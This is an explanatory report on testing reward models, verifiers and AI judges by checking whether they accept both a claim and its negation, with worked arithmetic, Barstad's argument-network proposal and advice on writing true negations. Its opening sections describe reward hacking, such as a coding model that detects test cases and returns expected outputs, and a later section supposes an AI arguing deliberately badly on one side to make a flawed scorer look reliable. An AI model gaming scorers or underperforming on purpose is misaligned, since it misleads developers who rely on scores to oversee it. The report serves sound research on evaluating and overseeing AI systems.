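# Testing whether a reward model or verifier will endorse contradictory claims

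## What is being tested, and where does the idea come from?

AI developers increasingly use other AI systems to grade their models' work. A scorer is a program or model that does this grading. It takes a claim or an answer, usually with the question behind it, and returns a number or a verdict. Testers can check a scorer without knowing the right answers by taking a claim and its negation, having someone make the best case for each, showing the scorer the two cases separately, and seeing whether it endorses both. Exactly one of the claims is true, so a scorer that endorses both must be wrong about one of them.

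### Scorers and their uses

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, which stands in for human approval or for correctness. Developers usually train one on comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model to give higher scores to the answers people picked. The standard recipe models the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to say that a reward model "accepts" a claim has to choose a cut-off first.

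A verifier accepts or rejects an answer. The simplest verifiers apply fixed rules, such as a script that compares the last number in a maths answer with a stored one, or runs a piece of code against a set of tests. A formal verifier, such as the proof assistant Lean, accepts a proof written in a strict logical language only if every step follows by the rules of that language. Other verifiers are language models that read a proof in ordinary prose and accept or reject it.

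A judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate answers or arguments. It takes written instructions, a question and one or more answers, and writes a grade, a preference or a probability, often after some reasoning. The categories overlap, since a judge that only writes "pass" or "fail" is also a verifier, but the distinctions matter little here.

Scores are used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each prompt, the scorer rates them, and the training procedure makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. A finished system may also write sixteen answers and show the user only the top-scoring one, which is called best-of-n selection. Benchmark makers use judges to grade free-text answers that a script couldn't grade. A scorer's error does the most harm in training. A wrong grade on a benchmark misleads its readers, but training reinforces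 whatever scores well, for good reasons or bad, so the model will exploit the same error thousands of times.

The result is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. A coding model may write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without fixing the bug. A model that writes essays may make them longer and more confident because its judge rates such essays highly. Someone who watches only the score will mistake these changes for progress.

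Many of a scorer's errors can be found with an answer key, by having it score answers already known to be right or wrong. But keys are often unavailable where a scorer would be most useful, such as for open questions in mathematics or a forty-page policy analysis, which has no single correct version. Experts can check some of this work by hand, but each item takes days, and this stops working once a model outperforms the available experts. The items that do have keys tend to be ones people can already solve, so a scorer's accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on harder ones.

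### Completeness and soundness

The terms "complete" and "sound" come from the theory of proof systems. A scorer is complete if an advocate can successfully argue true claims to it, and sound if no advocate can successfully argue false claims to it, however those claims are presented. A scorer that accepts every claim is complete but not sound, and one that rejects every claim is sound but not complete.

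If a reward model or verifier endorses two claims that contradict each other, at least one of its endorsements must be wrong. We can detect this error without knowing which claim, if either, is true.

In this report, a claim pair is a claim and its negation. An advocate is a model or person assigned to argue for one claim in the pair, whether or not it is true. In a consultancy, a single advocate tries to convince a judge, who has to guess what the other side would have said. In a debate, two advocates argue opposite sides before the same judge. Each can attack the other's case, and the judge usually has to name a winner.

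The test consists of two consultancies, one for each claim in a contradictory pair. A forced-choice debate could not replace it, because a judge who must pick one side cannot endorse both.

### One claim pair, worked through

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 as prime, meaning that it has no divisors except 1 and itself. The claim pair in this example is "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" and "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime".

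In the first session, an advocate argues that the number is prime. The advocate can truthfully say that Mersenne listed it as prime, that the exponent 67 is prime (which is necessary for the number to be prime), and that a search for factors up to a hundred million finds none. The judge reads the case and accepts or rejects the claim.

In the second session, the judge has no memory of the first. A different advocate argues that the number is not prime, offers two factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, and invites the judge to multiply them. This advocate is right, and the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented those factors in 1903. The judge again accepts or rejects the claim.

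Four things can happen.

| Outcome | Verdicts in the example | What an observer without the answer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true side accepted | "Not prime" accepted, "prime" rejected | The scorer took one side |
| Only the false side accepted | "Prime" accepted, "not prime" rejected | The scorer took one side |
| Both accepted | Both claims accepted | The scorer accepted a false claim |
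| Neither accepted | Both claims rejected | The scorer failed to accept a true claim |

The first two rows are the best and the worst result, and they can't be told apart without an answer key. The test is designed to find double acceptance, the third row, because that error can be detected without a key. The fourth row, double rejection, is a failure of completeness, though often a milder one. It is a contradiction only if the judge declares each claim false, rather than writing "not convinced" twice.

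When the correct answers are known, as in some experiments, two more numbers can be measured. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of claim pairs in which the scorer accepts the true claim, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share in which it accepts the false claim. The difference, t − f, is the truth advantage. In an invented example with 100 pairs, a scorer accepts only the true claim in 60, only the false claim in 10, both in 20 and neither in 10. Then t is 80%, f is 30% and the truth advantage is 50 percentage points. An observer without the answers sees only that the scorer accepted one claim in 70 pairs, both in 20 and neither in 10, but can still put limits on how often it errs.

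The test applies when a high score means, or its users take it to mean, that a claim is true or an answer is correct. A scorer that rates the quality of arguments may properly give high scores to both sides, because there can be good arguments for a false claim. For example, a school debate judge may give high marks to speakers on both sides without being inconsistent, because the marks are for speaking.

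### Argument networks

An early and unusually full statement of the test appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Tor Økland Barstad posted a three-part series there, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, about whether people who had built a superhuman AI system they could not trust might use it to get one they could. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The posts were *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (21 June), *Making it harder for an AGI to "trick" us, with STVs* (9 July) and *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* (13 December 2022). The last post drew little attention. *AI assisted alignment*, a listing of posts on the subject, shows it with ten points and five comments.

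The post contains no experiments, and Barstad says the techniques are not for any AI system of the time. He addresses how to get trustworthy answers from a machine that is far cleverer than its operators and whose goals do not include telling the truth. Simply reading the machine's arguments is risky, since a clever enough arguer might persuade people of anything. Barstad therefore proposes changing what the machine must hand over and who examines it.

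The machine submits an argument network. Each node contains either an assumption, which a reviewer can agree with or not, or one step of inference, which the reviewer can check. The conclusion of one node serves as an assumption in others. The network explicitly marks these links and the definitions of terms, and it clears up ambiguous grammar. Somebody who agrees with every node has agreed with the whole argument. As far as possible, a reviewer sees one node at a time, ideally without knowing what the whole argument is about. This makes the reviewer less likely to be swayed by rhetoric or by wanting the conclusion to be true.

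The examiners are also mostly AI systems. Barstad supposes that these separate systems can predict whether various human reviewers would agree with a node, how confidently, and whether they would find its terms clear. These predictions are the "assessment predictions" of the title. Using them keeps the operators away from text that might manipulate them and allows for arguments too long for anyone to read in full. Barstad admits that the existence of such systems is a large assumption.

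A score function then turns this into a rating for the network. Predicted agreement with the nodes counts for a good deal, and agreement from reviewers who are hard to fool counts for more. One sign that a reviewer is easy to fool is that a system can predict arguments that would lead the reviewer to accept inconsistent claims. The rating may also depend on whether the network contains vague terms, skipped steps or kinds of reasoning that often mislead people. It may depend on the network's structure as well: how many assumptions it needs, how long its chains of inference are, and whether more than one path leads to the conclusion.

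Barstad sketches a way to estimate how likely the nodes are to support the conclusion. The method assigns each node some chance of being wrong and estimates which nodes would fail together, as two nodes that make the same inference in different words would. It then repeatedly draws at random which nodes hold and checks whether the nodes that hold are enough to support the conclusion. In a made-up example, a single chain of twenty independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, holds about 82% of the time. If a second, independent chain of the same length leads to the same conclusion, at least one of the two holds about 97% of the time.

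A stricter score function would give zero to any network that breaks a rule, and would permit only a short list of argument forms. In one toy form, a thing belongs to category one, everything in category one belongs to category two, and so the thing belongs to category two. The machine may only fill in the names of the thing and the two categories, such as "Socrates", "human" and "mortal". On this view, having fewer and more rigid forms gives the machine fewer ways to hide a trick.

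### Wiggle room and the contest to expose it

To test whether a score function of this kind works, Barstad proposes having AIs argue as well as they can for a claim and also for its negation. The function has "wiggle room" to the extent that it lets arguments for contradictory conclusions both score highly. One cut-off Barstad suggests for a high score is 80% of the best score that any output could get.

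The notion applies to any rule for accepting outputs. In the post's small example, a machine that argues that 97 is not prime must supply a list of integers whose product is 97. As worded, the rule is flawed, because 1 and 97 satisfy it even though 97 is prime. Requiring at least two integers, each greater than 1, fixes this. No such list exists for 97, but Cole's factors provide one for 2⁶⁷ − 1. Rules this reliable are easy to find in arithmetic and hard to find nearly everywhere else, so the proposal has AIs help search for them.

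That search is a contest in which some AIs propose score functions and others earn points if they can expose a function's flaws by building high-scoring networks for contradictory conclusions. In one variant, an AI adds nodes to another AI's network and wins if the merged network contains high-scoring nodes that contradict each other. Barstad calls the aim "failing visibly", meaning that an AI that can fool the reviewers should do best by showing that it can.

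A proposed score function must also have reach, meaning that for a wide range of questions, some answer can win a high score. Without this condition, a function that gives every network zero would win the contest, because it has no wiggle room, even though it is useless. Barstad expects the two aims to conflict. For instance, banning ambiguous terms should reduce both wiggle room and reach, and low wiggle room may turn out to be achievable only in mathematics and computer science.

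A score function could also avoid contradictions by favouring arguments for whatever conclusions its designer likes, which would make it consistent but untrustworthy. In the comments to *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, johnswentworth (2023) raised a similar objection, that ruling out contradictory conclusions is not enough to make a function reward truth. Barstad agreed that low wiggle room is necessary but not sufficient, and *Tor Økland Barstad's Shortform* makes the same concession.

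The proposed remedy is to restrict the score functions. Operators would cap the length of the code so that it cannot hold a long list of favoured conclusions. They would also limit the questions that a function may put to the predicted reviewers, and hide the topic from the parts of the function that do not need it. Then they would repeat the test one level up, checking whether, among all the score functions that obey the restrictions and have little wiggle room of their own, one gives a high score to an argument for P while another gives a high score to an argument for not-P. If so, Barstad notes in a reply to johnswentworth, at least one of the two conclusions must be wrong, and the restrictions have failed. If the functions all converge on the same conclusions, that is some evidence that they reward good argument, but not proof, since the restrictions might share a bias that nobody has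 noticed.

The test depends on the AIs trying equally hard on both sides. If an AI argued brilliantly for x and deliberately badly for not-x, a function that can be fooled would look reliable. Barstad recognizes this problem, but when the imaginary friend who questions him throughout the post asks how to rule it out, he leaves it as an exercise for the reader. Every practical version of the test has the same weakness. Accepting both claims proves an error regardless of how hard the advocates tried, but failing to find a double acceptance is informative only to the extent that they tried to produce one.

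*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, an unfinished draft by Barstad apparently from early 2023, describes a simple version of the idea. A machine writes mathematical proofs, other systems predict how mathematicians would judge each step, and the machine is then asked to prove both x and not-x. The first result might well be that mathematicians will accept almost anything if each step seems plausible. Barstad treats that as a baseline. One could then discard steps on which reviewers would not be confident, or give more weight to reviewers who are hard to fool, and measure after each change whether proving both x and not-x had become harder. This can be a matter of degree, so the rules for accepting steps have improved if a contradiction that used to take ten acceptable steps now takes ten thousand.

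### Bare claims and argued claims

Running the test requires only a scorer, some claim pairs and, in the fuller version, advocates. The networks and the predicted reviewers are unnecessary.

The static version of the test also leaves out the advocates. The experimenter gives the scorer the bare claim "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime", records the verdict, and in a separate session gives it "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime". This requires few resources and catches faults unrelated to persuasion, such as a general bias towards accepting claims, or verdicts that change with a claim's wording.

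In the adversarial version, each claim comes with an argument optimised to get the scorer to accept it. The optimisation may be as light as telling a language model to be persuasive. Heavier forms include having the advocate write many arguments and submit the one the scorer rates highest, or training the advocate directly against the scorer. Wiggle room in Barstad's sense belongs to this version because it concerns the best arguments anyone could build. Any actual run of the test tries only some of the possible arguments.

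A scorer can do well on bare claims and badly on the adversarial version, or the reverse. A judge that has memorized Cole's factors may reject the bare claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, then accept it when it comes with a fluent page about Mersenne's list and the failed search for small factors. A judge that has no information about the number may accept both bare claims, but do better when only one advocate can offer a multiplication to check. The adversarial version is closer to how a scorer is used as a training signal, because a model in training is in effect an advocate with a great many attempts.

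## What follows when a scorer accepts both a claim and its negation?

When a scorer accepts both a claim and its negation, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, because one of the statements must be false. We can detect this error without an answer key. The same reasoning applies beyond claims and their negations.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the general principle. If people can check how several inputs are related, such as one claim being the negation of another, they can tell how the correct answers must be related without knowing those answers. If the model's outputs violate that relation, at least one output is wrong. Their clearest example was chess, where rotating or mirroring the board in some positions cannot change who is winning. Doing so changed Leela Chess Zero's estimate of a player's winning chances by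 up to 69%, although the engine played far above human level. Even a beginner could see that at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing, in which they run a program on related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be.

The arithmetic below assumes that exactly one claim in each pair is true, so the second claim must be a real negation of the first. "The answer is 41" and "the answer is 43" don't meet this condition, because both may be false. A scorer that accepts both has made at least one mistake, but a scorer that rejects both may be right.

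### What the counts fix and what they leave open

Across many pairs, let D be the share in which the scorer accepts both members, N the share in which it accepts neither, a the share in which it accepts only the true claim, and b the share in which it accepts only the false one. Testers without an answer key can measure a + b, but not a or b separately.

Every pair falls into one of these four groups, so a + b + D + N = 1. The scorer accepts the true member in the a pairs and the D pairs, which makes the true acceptance rate t = a + D. By the same reasoning the false acceptance rate is f = b + D. Adding them gives

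t + f = a + b + 2D = 1 + D − N.

Counting acceptances gives the same result. A pair contributes two acceptances if the scorer accepts both claims, one if it accepts only one of them, and none if it rejects both. The average pair therefore contributes 1 + D − N acceptances, each of either a true claim or a false one.

Two bounds come almost free. The scorer accepts the false member in every doubly accepted pair, so f is at least D. It rejects the false member in every doubly rejected pair, so f is at most 1 − N. Together:

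D ≤ f ≤ 1 − N.

The same limits hold for t, so they can't show that the scorer favors true claims. The truth advantage, t − f, equals a − b because D cancels, so it depends entirely on the split pairs. Testers without a key don't know which claim in each of those pairs is true. The counts therefore show only that the truth advantage lies between −(1 − D − N) and +(1 − D − N).

The test gives the same perfect result, D = 0 and N = 0, to a scorer that is always right, one that is always wrong, and one that tosses a coin once per pair to decide which claim to accept.

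Testers should also report D and N separately. A scorer that accepts both sides in a fifth of pairs and rejects both in another fifth has t + f = 1, the same total as a scorer that never contradicts itself.

### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose a scorer judges 200 pairs. It accepts both members in 30 (D = 0.15), rejects both in 20 (N = 0.10) and accepts only one member in the other 150, so t + f = 1.05. The following three scorers would produce these same counts.

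| What happened in the 150 split pairs | t | f | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| True side accepted in all 150 | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.75 |
| True side accepted in 146, false side in 4 | 0.88 | 0.17 | +0.71 |
| False side accepted in all 150 | 0.15 | 0.90 | −0.75 |

The first would be a decent scorer. The last is one whose advice a sensible person would reverse.

The counts still give a minimum for the scorer's errors. It accepted 210 claims, two in each of the 30 pairs and one in each of the 150. At least 30 of those acceptances, or 14%, were wrong. A developer who needs acceptances to be right 95% of the time can rule out this scorer for claims like these without labelling any of them.

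Finding t and f separately requires knowing which claim is true in at least some pairs. If a labelled sample shows that t = 0.88, the identity gives f = 1.05 − 0.88 = 0.17, so the middle row is correct. Any error in t causes an equal and opposite error in f, and pairs with known answers tend to be easier. If the scorer accepts 88% of true claims in the labelled pairs but only 80% over the whole set, the real f is 0.25.

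Testers can use fewer labels by sampling only from the split pairs. Since D and N are already known, labelling a doubly accepted or doubly rejected pair adds nothing to the estimate of t or f. They can then find the share s of sampled pairs in which the scorer accepted the true claim, and compute the truth advantage as (2s − 1)(1 − D − N). Here s is 146/150, which again gives 0.71.

### Probabilities and the bettor

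Many judges return a probability instead of a verdict. The probabilities they give to a claim and its negation should add up to one.

Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and, in a separate session, gives its negation 0.6. Treat each probability as the price at which the judge would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A bettor can sell the judge both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps $0.30 whether or not the claim is true. If the judge had instead given 0.4 and 0.3, the bettor could have bought both tickets for $0.70 and collected $1.

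Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with a smaller excess. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.51 in both a statement and its negation would pay $1.02 for tickets that return exactly $1. The encyclopedia's longer entry of the same title notes that the loss is certain only if the bets take place, so a person can avoid it by declining to bet. This hardly matters for a scorer, because the bets are hypothetical and serve only to measure the size of the contradiction.

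A more serious limit is that scores can sum to one and still be wrong. A judge that gives every false claim 0.95 and every true claim 0.05 passes the sum test on every pair, and so does a judge that answers 0.5 to everything. On arithmetic claims, the 0.5 judge breaks strict versions of the probability rules, which require a necessary truth such as "2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime" to get probability one. A bettor who had multiplied Cole's factors could win money from this judge with certainty. But 0.5 seems a reasonable answer from a judge that has no idea, and the encyclopedia's entry makes a similar point about people who are unsure of a logical truth. Requiring the scores to sum to one is a weaker demand than full coherence, but it is more useful for this test.

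Averaged over all pairs, the total probability a judge gives to a claim and its negation equals its average probability for true claims plus its average probability for false ones. If every probability is 0 or 1, this average is 1 + D − N, which is the identity above. As with verdicts, the sum of the two averages can be computed without an answer key, but their difference can't.

How far from one is too far? Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted a measure that would tolerate noise, because a forecaster that says 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not broken. Theirs also uses a bettor, but the bettor trades with a market maker that moves its price as trading goes on, so the profit shrinks as the contradiction disappears. With p for the claim's probability and q for the negation's, the guaranteed profit is

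−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

For scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the bettor's profit is about 0.095. The bettor does best by moving the claim's price from 0.70 to about 0.555 and the negation's from 0.60 to about 0.445, where the two add up to one. Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure when the profit reached 0.01, a threshold they chose by hand and roughly the profit from 0.5 and 0.6. Those two scores add up to 0.1 too much, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.1 too little, but the second pair gives a profit of about 0.057 because the formula penalizes the same gap more heavily near the extremes. That seems right, since rating something nearly impossible is a stronger claim than rating it a toss-up.

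The measured inconsistency rate can depend heavily on how large a score difference is tolerated. Fluri and colleagues tested a chess engine on 200,000 artificial positions, which it scored from −1 to 1. Its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.75 in 0.02%, and either figure could be reported as the inconsistency rate.

Testers can also turn probabilities into verdicts by setting a cut-off, which has to be at least one half. A judge that gives 0.55 to a claim and 0.45 to its negation is coherent, yet it would accept both at a cut-off of 0.4. With a cut-off above one half, a coherent judge cannot accept both. The judge that gave 0.7 and 0.6 accepts both at a cut-off of 0.5, only one at 0.65, and neither at 0.8.

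### Reward scores have no natural threshold

Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a reward model's scores. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls such a model "not an absolute measurement device".

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives a short proof that adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores, even a different constant for each prompt, does not change the training loss or the ranking of any prompt's answers. Two reward models with the same training loss and rankings may therefore differ completely in which claims they score above 2.

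If testers present a claim and its negation as two answers to one prompt, such as "Is 2⁶⁷ − 1 prime?", both scores contain the same unknown constant, which cancels when the scores are compared. But the comparison is another forced choice, so it can't reveal that the scorer accepts both answers. The predicted probabilities that a person prefers "yes" to "no" and "no" to "yes" always add up to one, because σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1. If the testers instead put each claim in its own prompt, each score has its own unknown constant, so a common cut-off may be stricter for one claim than for the other.

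One answer is to choose a cut-off on labelled data and hope it carries over to new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried something similar with six reward models, though for helpfulness rather than truth. They found the score that kept the top 30% of answers in one half of a dataset. The same score kept a tolerable 26% to 35% of the other half, but 46% to 60% of a second dataset for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers, since the datasets used different sources, but a tester could not tell this from the scores.

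Another approach is to add a neutral option and check whether each claim scores higher. For example, a reward model might give these invented scores to three answers to the same prompt: 3.2 for "yes, it is prime", 2.9 for "no, it is not" and 1.0 for "I can't tell". The formula predicts that a person would prefer "yes" to the neutral answer 90% of the time, and "no" to the neutral answer 87% of the time. In this sense, the reward model endorses both claims, and adding 100 to all three scores would not change the predictions.

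The weak point of this comparison is the neutral answer. People often dislike being told "I can't tell", and a reward model trained on their choices will have learned to score that answer low. Both claims may then beat it because both answer the question. The score would still be an unreliable sign of correctness, but the fault would be a preference for definite answers rather than a mistake about prime numbers. A tester could try several neutral answers to see whether the result holds.

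*Poolwise* gives some reason to be careful with a neutral baseline. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied the same idea by subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt. They then kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts. Human ratings of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. So although training leaves the per-prompt constant free, in practice it had carried some information about quality. The drop also depended on the references, and in some cases was up to 0.09 points larger with six references from one model than with twelve from two.

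A third approach changes the training data. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let the people who compare answers reject all of them. The reward model learns to score this "outside option" as zero, and an answer's score becomes the log-odds that a person would choose it over rejecting everything. A positive score therefore means the answer is acceptable. This gives the test the zero point it needs, although it marks what people will accept, which may not be what is true. The standard for acceptance also varies with the prompt, because people demand more precision from a factual answer than from a poem. The zero point is also easily shifted by how the training data is weighted. By Rho and Lee's formula, doubling the weight of the "reject all" cases relative to the other choices lowers every score by log 2, about 0.69, and turns some acceptances into rejections.

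Testers have to state which definition they use. Any reward model will accept both a claim and its negation if the cut-off is low enough, and neither if it is high enough. A reward model's double acceptance rate therefore means little on its own, so it is better to give D and N at several cut-offs.

### When rejecting both sides is right

N mirrors D in the arithmetic, but a double rejection is a contradiction only if the judge calls both claims false. A verifier that requires proof may reject both without calling both false. In 1990, such a verifier shown the best available arguments for and against Fermat's last theorem should have rejected both claims, because Andrew Wiles had not yet found his proof. Rejecting both would have been correct even though one of them was true.

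Some procedures reject by default. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), "reject" means only that the review ended without accepting the claim, as happens when the reviewer runs out of time. The paper's running example is a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. The claim breaks down into a list of requirements, say 20, and an organizer checks requirements drawn at random. If the schedule has a clash, each draw has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing it. To hold the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organizer needs 59 passed checks in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05. An organizer with time for only 30 checks will therefore reject even a flawless schedule. The organizer will also reject the opposite claim, that there is a clash somewhere, because its advocate has no clash to point to,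 and both rejections are correct under the rules.

(With only 20 requirements a real organizer would go down the list. The random method makes sense when the list is too long for that, and then the number of checks grows with it.)

Zhang and colleagues bound the two kinds of error separately, and their bounds also apply to claim pairs. Suppose a review accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time and an honestly argued true claim at least 90% of the time. Since D can't exceed f and N can't exceed 1 − t, testers should expect the review to accept both claims in at most 5% of pairs and reject both in at most 10%. Each further check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected because of a bad answer or a reviewer's mistake. A developer can therefore usually lower D by tolerating a higher N.

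Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. In a safety review, rejecting a true claim means a second look, while accepting a false one may do much more harm. But a low D is not informative without N, since a scorer that rejects everything also has D = 0.

The easiest way to find out what a rejection means is to ask two questions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) ask a judge whether it can verify a statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. "Neither" then means a gap in what the judge knows, and "both" means a contradiction. Their example of a justified "neither" is the statement that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, which the judge could not settle because people disagree about who discovered America. Contradictions were more common overall, with "both" on about 30% of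 items and "neither" on 10% to 20%. Newer models have since replaced the judges tested.

The 1492 case also shows that some double rejections are the testers' fault. If "discovery" is ambiguous, the claim and its intended negation may not contradict each other, so the testers can't assume that exactly one is true.

### Finding which verdict is wrong

When a scorer accepts both a claim and its negation, one of the two verdicts is wrong, but as Fluri and colleagues write, "we cannot know which one, a priori". If the scorer is a formal proof checker, its other verdicts are also in doubt, because in classical logic anything can be proved from a contradiction.

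Accepting a claim scored 0.7 and dropping its negation, scored 0.6, amounts to the forced choice again. It removes the contradiction from the records, but the scorer may still be wrong, because the higher score may be the inflated one. An advocate's good prose, for example, could have raised it.

Paleka and colleagues tried a more careful repair in 2024. They built a forecaster that adjusted a language model's probabilities for several related questions until the bettor's profit disappeared, much as 0.70 and 0.60 become 0.555 and 0.445 above. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks they were optimized for, but they did no better on other checks and predicted actual outcomes no more accurately. The adjustment used only the model's own probabilities, so it added no information about which of them were wrong.

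That information has to come from outside the scorer, such as from a calculation, an experiment or an expert. An expert can at least use the double acceptances to decide where to look for errors. In the 200-pair example, each of the 30 doubly accepted pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict. If t is 0.88, only four of the 150 split pairs contain wrong verdicts.

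## How is such a test built and run?

The arithmetic is valid only if each pair contains exactly one true claim, and the counts are informative only if the test treats both claims the same way. Most of the effort in running the test goes into meeting these two conditions. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose claims from the field in which the scorer will be used. Include some whose truth is already known, say 50, and a few so easy that a failure on them would point to a fault in the set-up.
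2. Write the negation of each claim. Among the claims with known answers, make the sentence containing "not" the true one about half the time.
3. Check every pair. Someone who did not write it, or a model other than the scorer, asks whether both claims could be true and whether both could be false. If either could happen, repair the pair or drop it.
4. Produce an argument for each claim, using the same model, instructions, length limit and number of attempts on both sides. Skip this step in the static version of the test.
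5. Show the scorer one claim, with its argument, in a fresh session and record the verdict. Then show it the other claim in another fresh session, with the same instructions.
6. Repeat both sessions, ten times if the budget allows, and run them again with the claims reworded.
7. Count the pairs in which the scorer accepted both claims, neither claim or exactly one, and those in which it gave no usable verdict.
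8. Report the counts together with how hard the advocates tried.

### Writing a true negation

The test needs pairs of contradictory statements, where exactly one of the two must be true. People trying to write such pairs often produce contraries instead, which cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, "the best drug is A" and "the best drug is B" are contraries, since the best drug may be C.

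Words such as "all" and "every" often lead to faulty negations. The negation of "all the patients recovered" is "at least one patient did not recover". "None of the patients recovered" is too strong, because the original claim is also false if only half of them recovered. Conditions can also be mishandled. The negation of "every odd number in the list is prime" is "the list contains an odd number that is not prime", and an even number that is not prime would not contradict the claim. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents develop formal proofs. When an agent claims to have refuted a proposition by proving its negation, a separate judge accepts the refutation only if it negates the whole proposition, including every quantifier and premise.

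Claims joined by "and" or "but" are also easy to negate incorrectly. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) illustrates the edits used in one reading test with the sentence "He didn't go to the store, but he went to the park." In one edit he went to the store but not the park, and in another he went to both. Each edit contradicts the original, but neither is its negation, because the original and the edit are both false if he went to neither place. The negation is "he went to the store, or he did not go to the park, or both", which people are unlikely to write without working it out first.

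Prefixes can mislead as well. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, collected 214 English expressions of negation, most of them words with a prefix or suffix, such as "uncomfortable". A person can be neither comfortable nor uncomfortable, so the two words are contraries for most purposes, whereas a number must be either prime or not prime. Double negatives can also mislead. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) points out that "not not x" does not always mean x, and a familiar example is "not unhappy", which need not mean "happy".

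Some claims contain a presupposition, something they take for granted. "The factory has stopped breaching its emissions limit" and "the factory has not stopped breaching its emissions limit" both presuppose that the factory used to breach the limit. If it always obeyed the limit, a careful judge might reject both claims. Stating only what the factory emits now avoids this problem. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a test of image generators, handles the same problem by first checking that every object named in the request is in the picture. Without that check, a picture with no bench might seem to satisfy a request for "a non-wooden bench".

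Vague claims need a number or a definition. People have different standards for calling a drug "fairly safe", so a tester could instead use the claim that fewer than 1% of the patients in a named trial had a serious side effect, which is true or false regardless of those standards. Value judgements are harder to fix and usually better left out, because people disagree about whether a statement like "inheritance tax is unfair" can be true or false at all. A tester could replace it with a claim about what most people in a given survey said, but that would test the scorer on surveys rather than fairness.

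If the truth of a claim changes with time, both claims in the pair need the same date. Fluri and colleagues did this in 2023 with a pair of forecasting questions on cryopreservation, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. They asked in one question whether any person frozen for more than a year would be resuscitated or emulated before 1 January 2200, and in the other whether no such person would be.

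Two bad pairs and their repairs:

| Bad pair | What is wrong | Repaired pair |
|---|---|---|
| "The best migraine drug is A." / "The best migraine drug is B." | Both are false if C is best, and "best" has no definition | "In this trial, patients on A averaged fewer migraine days than patients on B." / "In this trial, patients on A averaged at least as many migraine days as patients on B." |
| "All the company's factories have stopped breaching the limit." / "None of the company's factories have stopped breaching the limit." | Both are false if some factories have stopped, both presuppose past breaches, and neither has a date | "On 1 June 2026, each of the company's five factories was within the limit." / "On 1 June 2026, at least one of the company's five factories was over the limit." |

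The repaired pairs still presuppose that the trial measured migraine days and that the company had five factories. These presuppositions are harmless as long as the testers confirm them.

Language models can write negations in bulk, but the results have to be checked. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues had a model write the negated forecasting questions, each with detailed rules for deciding the outcome, while a program worked out the dates. A second model call then rejected any pair in which the rules for the second question did not negate the rules for the first.

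Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent check of this kind in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They built 126,756 negated questions by fixed grammatical rules, inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A language model then checked whether each question was grammatical, had only one reading, and negated the whole of the original statement. It rejected 17% of them. Nearly all the rejected questions failed the third check, and 84% of those failures involved "never", which adds a reference to time. For example, "what is never the capital of India?" covers all of history. The checker may have been too strict. Three of the researchers judged 240 of the questions and were unanimous on the third check for only 77%, so testers can expect some disagreement even over pairs that look simple.

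### Whether the scorer reads the "not"

A scorer may accept both claims because it misread one of them, even if no advocate misled it. If it misses the word "not", it is in effect judging the same claim twice and will probably give the same verdict both times. Misreading therefore increases the number of pairs in which the scorer accepts both claims and the number in which it rejects both.

Current models misread negation, at least in some settings. Yoon and colleagues asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and, separately, "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer to the second. The models gave the same answer to the negated version of 37% to 71% of the questions they had first answered correctly. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Repetition was more common when a model was more confident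 in its original answer, although higher confidence should make that answer easier to avoid in the negated version.

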